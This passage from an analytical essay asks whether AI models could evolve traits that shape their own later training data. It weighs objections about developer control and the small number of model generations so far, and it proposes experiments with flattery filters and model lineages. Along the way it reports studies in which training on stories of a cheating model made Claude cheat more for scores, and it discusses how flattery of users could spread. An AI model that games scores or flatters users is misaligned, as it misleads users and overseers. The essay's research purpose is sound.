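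The objection is stronger against complex adaptations, which selection builds from many small, inherited changes. AI developers introduce most new variants on purpose, so a complex ability to shape later training data is more likely to come from training that rewards something similar than from blind selection among finished models.

#### Developers control the data

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes scenarios about misaligned AI, is not worried that such stories will come true because models read them. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group argues that later training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does, that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that developers could remove harmful text if it proved to matter.

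The group cites an experiment in which training Claude on documents that described it as a model that cheats to get high scores made it cheat more. Even simple further training on how to behave removed most of the tendency. Tice and colleagues' main result for misaligned documents fits this well, but their late additions fit it less well, and the 150,000 transcripts in Opus 4's training data were not a negligible amount. Developers also can't remove a trait by deleting every mention of it if lists of numbers can transmit it.

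Still, control by developers makes a difference. Like breeders, developers select for traits they want and can see. This should work against obvious faults, such as references to Jones Foods. It protects much less against traits that users enjoy and companies profit from, because developers' own choices may favour those traits.

#### There have been too few generations

Chatbots have been popular only since late 2022, so slow changes like those in soil would hardly have begun. Each company has also released few major models, which makes it hard to tell selection from chance or from a change in company policy.

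But training can change a model far more in one generation than selection usually changes a population. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, 1 per cent of the training text cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. So although the small number of generations so far is a good reason to doubt that AI systems have already accumulated adaptations for altering their data, it is a weaker reason to expect that accumulating them would take long.

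### What developers could measure

Companies hold the records needed to separate the effects of filtering and training. Suppose flattery appears in 10 per cent of a chatbot's answers, 12 per cent of the answers that pass the company's filter, and 11 per cent of the next model's answers. The filter raised the share by two percentage points, and training lowered it by one. The Price equation separates selection from changes in transmission in the same way.

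To find out whether the filter favours flattery itself, the company could remove the flattery from a random half of the flattering answers and change nothing else. If these passed as often as the unchanged half, the filter was favouring something else that accompanied the flattery. This experiment would be much easier than silencing a heart without changing anything else about it.

Showing that flattery spreads because of its effect on later data would take a longer experiment. A company could start several lineages of models that differ in how much they flatter, and give each its own group of users. In half of the trials, each lineage would train on its own users' conversations and ratings. In the other half, the lineages would exchange these data every round, as in context swapping. The company would use the same rule in both halves to decide which lineages to continue. If flattering lineages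 did better only when they kept their own data, the likely cause would be flattery's effect on those data. If they did equally well in both halves, the immediate appeal of flattery would be enough to explain their success.

The lineages would need different starting models, because closely related models could pass traits to one another through the exchanged data. The models would also need to be small. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, far too much to repeat for dozens of lineages over many generations. Retraining an existing small model, as Dodgson and colleagues did, would take much less computing.
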